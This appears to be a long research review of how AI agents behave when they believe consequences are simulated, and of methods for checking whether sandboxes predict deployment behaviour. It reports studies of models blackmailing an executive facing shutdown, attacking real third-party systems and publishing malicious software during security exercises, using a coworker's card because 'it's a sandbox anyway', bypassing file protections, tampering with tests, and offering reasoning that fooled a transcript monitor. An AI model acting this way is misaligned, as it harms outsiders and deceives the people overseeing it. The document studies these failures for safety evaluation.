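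The instruction to make money also has a large effect. Arena agents are told to run their business profitably, and Li and colleagues found no instruction for or against deception or collusion in the 52 prompt records they could search. Petersson told Latent Space that misconduct stopped when Andon Labs told models that their score depended only on ethics, not on money. Prompts between these extremes produced misconduct some of the time. An owner can therefore prevent much of this behavior by stating what the agent must not do for profit, but a test with such a prompt would not show what the agent does when the owner leaves those limits out.

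The same instruction can affect models quite differently. The founders told Seymour Cash to put profit first, but after long conversations with the shopkeeping agent, it usually agreed to give the customer an exception. Petersson suspects that both agents were still inclined to act as helpful assistants. An owner who had tested only those models would have worried about giveaways and had little reason to expect their successors to form a cartel.

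## What agents do when they believe the consequences are not real

Claude Fable 5 skipped a refund because its vending customers were simulated, and no real customer lost money. The same reasoning is dangerous when a model mistakes real people for simulated ones. Models made this mistake several times in 2026, and the investigations that followed provide the best evidence so far on whether an agent's belief about its surroundings affects its behavior.

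### Blackmail in real and test scenarios

In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email account. From the messages, a model would learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

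The researchers did not control whether Opus 4 believed it was in a test in each run, so that belief may not be why it held back. Something else could have influenced both the belief and the decision.

Suppose a model reasons carefully in 40 of 100 runs and skims in the other 60. When it reasons carefully, it calls the situation a test 80% of the time and commits blackmail 5% of the time. When it skims, the figures are 10% and 60%. In this example, its belief has no effect on blackmail, yet it commits blackmail in about 53% of the runs it calls real and 14% of those it calls a test. A model might also lean toward an action first and then describe the situation in a way that fits that action.

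The word "test" is ambiguous too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's awareness that its surroundings are simulated from its awareness that someone is testing its conduct. The two kinds of awareness can push a model's behavior in opposite directions, and Opus 4 could have meant either or both.

Later comparisons don't all agree. In *SayDo* (2026), where models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the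 8 in which it didn't, a difference far too small to be evidence of an effect.

### Seven runs on the open internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models acted on real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find hidden data, called a flag, on a fictional company's machines. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The four cases involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

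When Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. By then it had run experiments on the transcripts as well as read them.

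In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognized that the exercise was simulated, but kept describing its surroundings as simulated after it reached the real internet. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it, which probably limited the damage. The model also got into a real security company's database.

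### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly called the evidence real after only about 1% of its actions (three cases). It described the output as part of the simulation after 72% and didn't address the question after the other 27%.

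Some of this gap is reasonable. The copies were answering a direct question, while the model in the run was working on something else. It also had good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions ruled out internet access. Suppose those instructions left it 99% sure that the internet was simulated. One output that was twice as likely to appear with a real internet as with a simulated one would barely lower that confidence. But seven such outputs, if independent, would multiply the odds of a real internet by 2⁷ = 128, from 1:99 to 128:99, which is better than even.

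The outputs were not independent of one another, because a good replica would get many details right at once. Still, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions without systematically testing whether its surroundings were real. It interpreted signs of reality as evidence of a good simulation. For example, when automated scanners installed its software, it treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

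Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and to nearly zero by the time the model published the software. It later jumped to about 40% right after the system replaced the long transcript with a summary. The model's own earlier reasoning may therefore have influenced its answers more than new evidence did.

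The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to at most 1% or 2% when asked to justify going ahead.

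Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for hidden doubts about whether its surroundings were simulated. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, one tool that translates this activity into words produced a description of something real. Such tools can produce made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

### Changing what the model saw

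To find out whether the evidence affected the model's actions, Anthropic used resampling: re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, often after editing what it has just seen. One set of re-runs started just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. Without added evidence, the model said in about 11% of re-runs that the target might be real. Adding signs of a real system, such as realistic security certificates, raised this to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs with or without the added signs. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real software index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

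The model expressed some doubt in 88% of re-runs, but this doesn't mean it was 88% sure that the target was real. If the evidence had raised its estimate of that chance from 1% to 10%, it might have mentioned the possibility much more often while still considering it unlikely. Its answers to a follow-up question about real-world impact suggest a smaller change. Across this point and an earlier one, the model acknowledged a possible impact in 10% of re-runs without added evidence and 17% with evidence of a real system, and the margins of error overlapped.

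Stating plainly that the target was real worked much better. Anthropic added one line to a tool's output to say that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, Mythos 5 never continued with its original way of publishing the software, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. The line contained no instruction to stop, so the model's belief about its target clearly could affect its actions.

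Reminders about the rules also worked, but their effect weakened within a few turns. At points close to harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other cases it studied closely.

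### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user of a fictional company's chat app when it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognized that the website and its users were real, but assumed they were part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.

When Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to use the company's system. But when Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the permission did not cover them. The model considered ownership or permission unprompted in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs.

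Anthropic then tested which kind of information would change its behavior:

| What Anthropic added | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 used the real system | Re-runs that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

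The model already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this unsurprisingly did not change its behavior, but information about permission changed it a lot. A more lifelike simulation would therefore do little to make an agent like Opus 4.7 more careful, though adding realistic notices and refusals might show whether the agent respects them.

### When an agent can't quit

An unreleased research model of roughly the same ability as Mythos 5 did more to check whether its surroundings were real. Partway through the exercise, the system automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. While searching for the target, the model reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet and broke into an unrelated system. Later it recognized a real company's name,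 declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

The model seems to have acted on its beliefs here, but it may also have backed off by chance. When Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did when Anthropic changed the company's name to a fictional one. Anthropic also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning. The model always backed off after a sentence saying the situation was real, never after one saying it was simulated, and 14% of the time after a neutral sentence. These are strong effects, although a model may follow a sentence in its own reasoning more readily than it would follow outside evidence.

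Another change worked without settling whether anything was real. Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. With this instruction, the model quit within four turns in every re-run that started from the point where it discovered its target was gone.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit after accidentally making its target unreachable. The quit command failed because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried it seven more times during the run. It eventually broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. The model never described its environment as simulated, so an agent can cause this kind of harm without believing that everything is fake. In real work, an agent can usually report that a task is impossible. A sandbox without this option may push an agent into misconduct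 that it would otherwise avoid.

### The same situation in a full simulation

In July 2026, UK AISI found similar behavior in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One of the 19 was an attempt to use fake identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code.

To measure how often models behave this way, Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Such actions include faking an identity, planting malicious software and deceiving a person.

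In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors. The two newer models caused severe harm only when they said the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did.

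These models were right that nobody could get hurt in the replication, whereas in the real incidents Mythos 5 ignored evidence that it was on the internet. The program that plays the other people and systems may also reveal that it is a simulation, for example by writing messages that read like a language model's. The replication can't show whether a model that notices this and then acts recklessly would be more careful with real people or would conclude that they were simulated too.

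The rates also depend heavily on the test. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI ran 100 simulated security scenarios and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic found much higher rates for the newer models, but this is not a contradiction, because it counted a wider range of actions and its program actively tried to provoke misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) in AISI's original tests on the real internet. Those tests used a different exercise, which the model could solve within the rules or fail without hurting anyone in most runs. Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models tested in both simulations, but neither simulation provides a rate that a developer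 could expect in deployment.

Test awareness also complicates comparisons between models. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) treats the effect of this awareness on the model's behavior as an open question. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. They may therefore have improved partly because they recognize tests better.

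### "It's a sandbox" in training

Mythos 5 may have learned some of this reasoning in training. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at large numbers of tasks, many of them in simulations. Anthropic searched this training for episodes in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that its surroundings were fake. About one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's episodes fit that description.

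Most of these episodes were tasks on simulated websites and computers, and in some, a flaw blocked the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried other approaches, such as inventing data, guessing passwords and resetting other people's accounts. In one task, it needed a credit card to buy a ticket but had access only to a coworker's. It noted that using the card without permission might be financial misuse, then used it because "it's a sandbox anyway".

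The model was right that these were sandboxes, and there was no coworker to receive the bill. But if nearly all of a model's experience comes from simulations, it may learn to assume it is in one whenever it isn't sure. It may also learn that breaking a rule in a simulation has no consequences unless the designers add a penalty.

It is unclear how much this contributed to the incidents. The behavior was rare, and on the website and computer tasks its rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late, which suggests that training didn't reward it consistently. But Opus 5, which behaved better in most of the re-runs and in the replication, had a higher rate late in training, 0.21%.

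There is better evidence that training can reduce such reasoning. Anthropic has built deliberately impossible tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure. It left early versions out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version, which started from the same point, scored about 4.1.

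### Cause, excuse or habit

There are three plausible explanations for what these agents did. They may have acted harmfully because they believed that nothing was real. They may have wanted to finish the task and used the simulation as an excuse. Or they may have learned in training to keep trying anything that might work, whatever they believed. Each explanation makes a different prediction about realism:

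| Explanation | What happens if a test becomes more realistic | What should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Belief drives conduct | The agent becomes more careful as its doubts grow | Clear evidence that people can get hurt |
| The belief is an excuse | The agent finds new excuses and mostly carries on | Explicit limits and an acceptable way to give up |
| Costless training formed a habit | Little changes | Training tasks in which reckless actions fail or cost something |

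Whether an agent believes the consequences are real clearly has some influence on what it does. Mythos 5 abandoned its plan when it was told in a single line that its target was live on the public internet, and the research model backed off every time it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. Belief could also explain why ordinary realism cues have a weak effect, if an agent needs to be nearly certain that the consequences are real before it stops.

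But a careful agent should stop at even a 5% chance of breaking into a stranger's system, because solving a practice exercise is worth very little. In a passage of its published principles for Claude that cheema quotes, Anthropic similarly calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" even when a model thinks it is in a test. A mistaken belief can't fully explain why Mythos 5 continued after admitting that it might be wrong.

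AISI's experiments on its own incident provide the strongest evidence that the belief that the consequences were not real was partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues applied up to 16 edits to the summary Mythos 5 was working from, to clarify that the programmer it was targeting was a real outsider. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

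Five of the other six models also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it also seemed more likely to suspect that its conduct was being tested. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

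The researchers also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the programmer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. Honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of simulation a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. In 12%, it treated a date in 2026 as suspicious, although the model itself was released that year. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than older, less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is not a good explanation.

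Timing probably helps explain why one sentence stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment when 16 edits failed to do so in AISI's. Anthropic's sentence was in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI's edits were spread through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, and the model had already begun to act against the programmer. Mythos 5 also quickly stopped following a reminder about scope, so information in an old summary may affect it much less than information it has just read.

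An agent's claim that everything is simulated can also mislead whoever supervises it. It misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the agent's reasoning, which included this claim, but about half when it could see only the messages and actions.

The evidence for a habit is more indirect. A habit is consistent with the momentum effect and with the improvement from training on impossible tasks, but that training could also work by making a model less determined to finish, and so less in need of excuses. The three explanations are compatible. The results fit an agent that strongly prefers to finish its task, accepts whichever account of its situation lets it do so, and stops only when the evidence or instructions leave no alternative. Making the sandbox slightly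 more realistic would mostly change such an agent's written reasoning rather than its actions.

To test whether an agent is honestly biased toward believing it is in a simulation or is using that belief as an excuse, researchers could reverse which belief is convenient. Suppose an agent can complete a task only by spending money from an account, and its instructions allow it to use real accounts but not simulated ones. Researchers could give it the same mixed evidence about whether the account is real under these instructions and under the opposite ones. An agent that has learned to expect simulations should call the account simulated about equally often in both cases. An agent looking for an excuse should say the account is whichever kind it is allowed to use.

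## How to test whether a sandbox predicts deployment

Making a sandbox more lifelike doesn't guarantee that it predicts deployment. The most direct check is to use the sandbox to forecast something about deployment, then compare the forecast with what happens. Other methods produce results sooner or help explain why a forecast failed.

### Forecast before release, check afterward

OpenAI's version of this check is called Deployment Simulation. It needs recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and a new model that the company has not yet released. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

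1. Draw a random sample of user messages, each with the conversation that led up to it, and delete everything that came after.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader and count how often each known misbehavior occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

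The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They registered a first set on March 6, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out. The forecasts they evaluated were registered on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

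They describe accuracy with a multiplicative error, which is the larger rate divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

For rare events, the ratio between the forecast and the real rate is a better measure of error than the difference. If a misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast of 1 is off by only 0.009 percentage points, but a developer who relied on it would face ten times as many cases as expected. Measured as a ratio, a perfect forecast has an error of 1, and forecasts of 15 and 6.67 would both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, counting both the GPT-5.4 forecasts and retroactive ones for earlier models.

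A forecast should also beat an easier guess, such as that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
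| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the no-change guess would have missed. The no-change guess was closer for fabricated facts and for calculator hacking, in which a model does sums in a web browser while appearing to search. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was not more accurate overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is useful because a developer mainly needs warning of large changes.

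The simulation also beat one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, both methods made predictions for 13 large changes in disallowed content. The simulation got the direction right for 12 and the older test for 7.

### Separating a bad simulator from changed users

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator again, this time on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. Call the original forecast F, the rate in this second simulation S and the actual rate A. Then

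A / F = (A / S) × (S / F)

A gap between A and S suggests an error in the simulator, because the prompts behind both come from the same deployment. S and F come from the same simulator, so a gap between them suggests a change in the users' prompts. If F is 4, S is 8 and A is 24, the simulator is off by a factor of 3 and the change in prompts adds a factor of 2, making the total error a factor of 6.

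The two errors can also cancel. If F is 10, S is 5 and A is 10, the forecast is perfect even though each part is off by a factor of 2. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, and the next forecast may fail if users change in a different way.

For GPT-5.4, a perfect simulator would have cut the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, and they have since corrected this. This is fairly good news, because a company can fix its own simulator more easily than it can predict what its users will do.

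Despite its sample size, the method covers only a single reply, so it can't show how an agent behaves after months of paying fees. The conversations also exclude business customers, coding agents and chats with attached files. But the basic procedure works for other forecasts. *SimGym* (2026) sends simulated shoppers through two designs of an online shop and counts how often their behavior changes in the same direction as real shoppers'.

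For pass/fail tests, *SimVerity* (2026) checks whether agents that pass in simulation fail in deployment. Wrongly passing an agent is usually worse than wrongly failing one, because it puts a bad agent in front of customers instead of only delaying a good one.

### Comparing transcripts

A developer can compare simulated transcripts with real ones before releasing a model. OpenAI did this for coding agents, which depend on files and online services that keep changing. Running an unreleased model on those services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools, using about 120,000 recorded runs of agents that OpenAI employees had worked with.

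A discriminator, a version of GPT-5.4, was given the beginning of a run and two possible endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If the endings were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated one half the time. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

The researchers then gave the tool simulator four kinds of extra context:

- the original ending of the run, including its tool results
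- the code as it stood at the time, which the simulator could run
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and replies
- read-only access to online services

With all four, the discriminator mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time. The original ending is especially useful for frictions because it records real connection failures that the simulator can reproduce, but it helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one. The researchers revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this discriminator, which they also strengthened, so a different discriminator might still detect the simulated endings.

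A related measure is how often a model labels a transcript as a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 gave this label to 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional benchmark runs. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people informally testing ChatGPT or doing schoolwork, so the model should label some transcripts as tests even in a perfect simulation.

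Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured the realism win rate of audits in which one model, the auditor, invents a coding job and plays the user and the tools while another model does the work. A judge compares the audit transcript with real transcripts, one pair at a time. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge considers the audit more realistic, so an audit that wins 8 of 25 comparisons scores 32%.

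Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In these audits, the auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program without changing its tests, including one that no honest fix could pass. The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the model tampered with the tests. Kissane and colleagues caution that a model might change its behavior only once it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

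The win rate depends heavily on the task and on the transcripts used for comparison. When the auditor staged a threat to shut the model down, using real code and prompts left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real code and prompts raised it to 19.3%. The judge also doubted genuine conversations when they involved harmful requests. A low win rate can therefore mean that the situation is unusual rather than that the simulation is poor.

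Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the model under test criticize the auditor's proposed moves. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

### Why a convincing transcript can have the wrong costs

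A judge that reads transcripts one at a time learns little about how often things happen. Suppose a real payment service times out on 5% of requests and its simulated version on 1%. Each simulated response may look exactly like a real one, so the judge can hardly tell the two services apart. But an agent that resends every timed-out payment will do so five times as often in deployment.

The size of a simulated cost is hard to judge by eye. Delivery charges of $2 and $25 look equally plausible, but the agent that performs best can differ between them. A developer has to compare the amount and frequency of each cost with real records, as Qu and Chen did when they checked their trading costs against a broker's.

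### Copying a real deployment

Andon Labs makes simulated copies of real businesses. Each copy starts with the agent's actual history and surroundings at a chosen moment, and the simulation produces a set of alternative continuations from there.

In June 2026, a radio station run by Google's Gemini played "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, at a listener's request. The agent apologized on air after other listeners explained the song's history. Andon Labs then copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. According to Petersson, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. In some runs, Gemini played the song even after noting that it had "historical baggage".

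The copies give a rough estimate of how often the mistake happens. If it appears in about half of 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%, and if it never appears, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Every trial also repeats the same request at the same station, so the experiment can't show how the models would handle a different song or a dishonest advertiser.

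Petersson says that copying makes models much less aware that they are in a simulation, particularly in the first few turns, but he gives no measured rate. During his talk, he copied the San Francisco store and asked the copy's agent whether it was in a simulation. The agent replied that it was running a very real store. One answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what the agent would assume while working.

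Once the copy starts running, simulated people replace the real customers and suppliers. They introduce the same errors as in other agent tests, and those errors can build up over a long run. Copying is therefore better suited to studying an agent's next decision than its behavior over the next year. A real history may keep the agent behaving for a while as if its customers were real, but it doesn't make later fees or penalties accurate.

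Outsiders can do something similar with public records. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had an auditor model continue it. They used three models and three situations, for 900 audits. In a sample of 90, the continuations had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for audits invented from scratch. In just five of the 900 audits, the model questioned in writing whether it was in a test.

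One of their situations comes close to an experiment on a single friction. The model needed to edit a file that the computer reported as read-only. All three models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra most often. Lim and Neo then repeated the same 100 sessions with a one-sentence project rule against editing such files or unlocking them. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions, so Kimi K3 replaced GPT-5.6 Terra as the model that looked worst.

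These results are limited because Claude had written every session's history and none of the three models was a Claude model, so each was continuing another model's work. In another situation, models were tempted to use a colleague's password, but some never came across it, so a low rate of password use there partly reflects a lack of opportunity.

### Switching frictions on and off

Lim and Neo's comparison works because it changes only the rule. A developer can extend it to several frictions with a factorial design, which tests every combination of frictions turned on or off. Liu and colleagues suggest adding adjustable timeouts, incomplete replies and hidden fees to agent tests, and a factorial design could vary each of these.

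Suppose a company wants to choose between two purchasing agents. Agent A bargains well but resends any order that the supplier doesn't confirm. Agent B pays slightly more for goods but checks before it resends. The sandbox has three switches:

- **Fees:** each delivery costs $10.
- **Failures:** one confirmation in ten goes missing, although the order went through.
- **Penalties:** the supplier charges $150 for each duplicate order. Without this switch, returning a duplicate costs only $10.

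These are invented results for average weekly profit:

| Fees | Failures | Penalties | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | $500 | $450 | $50 |
| On | Off | Off | $460 | $420 | $40 |
| Off | On | Off | $493 | $435 | $58 |
| Off | Off | On | $500 | $450 | $50 |
| On | On | Off | $456 | $405 | $51 |
| On | Off | On | $460 | $420 | $40 |
| Off | On | On | $388 | $435 | −$47 |
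| On | On | On | $396 | $405 | −$9 |

A developer who adds one friction at a time to the empty sandbox will see A win every test. Adding only penalties changes nothing, because an agent whose orders are always confirmed never sends duplicates. Adding only failures increases A's lead by about $10 on average, because B loses some sales while it checks. B wins only when both frictions are present. With penalties on, failures reduce A's lead by $73 instead of increasing it, which statisticians call an interaction.

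Adding fees doesn't change which agent wins, but it cuts A's orders from seven a week to four, which also exposes A to fewer duplicate charges. The developer should record each agent's decisions as well as its profit, including how many orders it places and how often it checks before resending one. A's first $150 charge could lead it to start checking, for example, even if its average profit barely changed.

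Eight combinations are manageable, but each extra switch doubles the number, so five switches need 32. Starting with everything on and removing one friction at a time takes fewer combinations. In this example, removing either failures or penalties puts A back ahead, so the test needs both. Removing fees leaves B ahead. This shortcut can miss frictions that have the same effect. If a supplier both fined the company and closed its account over duplicates, removing only one of these consequences might leave the ranking unchanged.

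The table also shows how precisely the developer needs to know a cost. With fees and failures on, A leads by $51 before penalties and sends 0.4 duplicates a week. B becomes the better choice once the penalty per duplicate exceeds 51 / 0.4, or about $128. The company doesn't need the exact figure if its suppliers' contracts put the charge well above or below that.

Random variation limits how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose weekly profit has a standard deviation of $60 between runs and each agent completes 20 runs per combination. The standard error of the difference between the agents' average profits is then 60 × √(2/20), or about $19. That is small enough to detect B's $47 advantage, but confirming its $9 advantage would take about 350 runs per agent. Giving both agents the same customers and the same failed confirmations reduces the number of runs needed, because much of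 the random variation then affects both equally.

For any friction that matters, the developer can add two test versions of the sandbox. One tells the agent about the cost but doesn't impose it, and the other charges the agent without telling it about the cost. If the agent changes its orders when it is only told about the cost, it is responding to the text. If it changes them only after paying, it is learning from its accounts. The developer still needs data from outside the sandbox to check whether the simulated charge matches the real one.

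### The precedent in robotics

Robotics researchers have long gotten that data by running the same control programs, called policies, in simulation and on real robots and correlating the scores. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several such comparisons. Scores from RoboWorld, a simulator that generates video of a robot's actions, had a correlation of 0.989 with real-world scores across eight policies. For a simulator built on Google's Veo video model, the correlation was 0.86 for a policy's performance across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones.

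A high correlation, like a matching ranking, doesn't show that the simulated success rates are accurate. If every agent succeeded half as often in the simulator as in deployment, the correlation would still be perfect.

A few real trials can correct a simulated success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated tasks. The developer also runs 50 tasks both ways, and the agent succeeds in 78% of them in the sandbox and 56% in reality. Subtracting the 22-point gap from 80% gives an estimate of 58%. SureSim, a robotics method, similarly combines many simulated trials with a few paired real ones and calculates a margin of error.

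Simulated trials help only if they predict which real trials will succeed. Even an unlimited number of them can reduce the margin of error from the real trials to no less than √(1 − ρ²) times its original size, where ρ is the correlation between paired simulated and real outcomes. At a correlation of 0.9, the margin can shrink by more than half. At 0.3, it can shrink by only about 5%, so the developer would do better to spend the money on more real trials. In SureSim's low-correlation test, adding simulated trials did not improve precision.

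### When the best data is private

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, so OpenAI has to check its own forecasts. Customers may also not want a company to use their conversations. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed their data to help improve its models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a public substitute. It is a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, WildChat's average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked OpenAI models by how often they misbehaved on WildChat, and again by how often they misbehaved in real use. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.57 across 18 kinds of misbehavior.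 Few studies have directly measured whether a test predicts how models rank in deployment, and this result suggests that WildChat is useful but unreliable for that purpose.

WildChat did much worse on the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for a group of eight that includes all six, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Old chats with few tools are a poor substitute for agents' work records. Public coding sessions like the ones Lim and Neo used are closer to those records, at least for programming.

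### Rare events and real money

A random sample also misses rare disasters. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs on average once every N trials, a tester needs about 3N trials. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, that means about 30 million conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its method at about one case per 200,000 messages.

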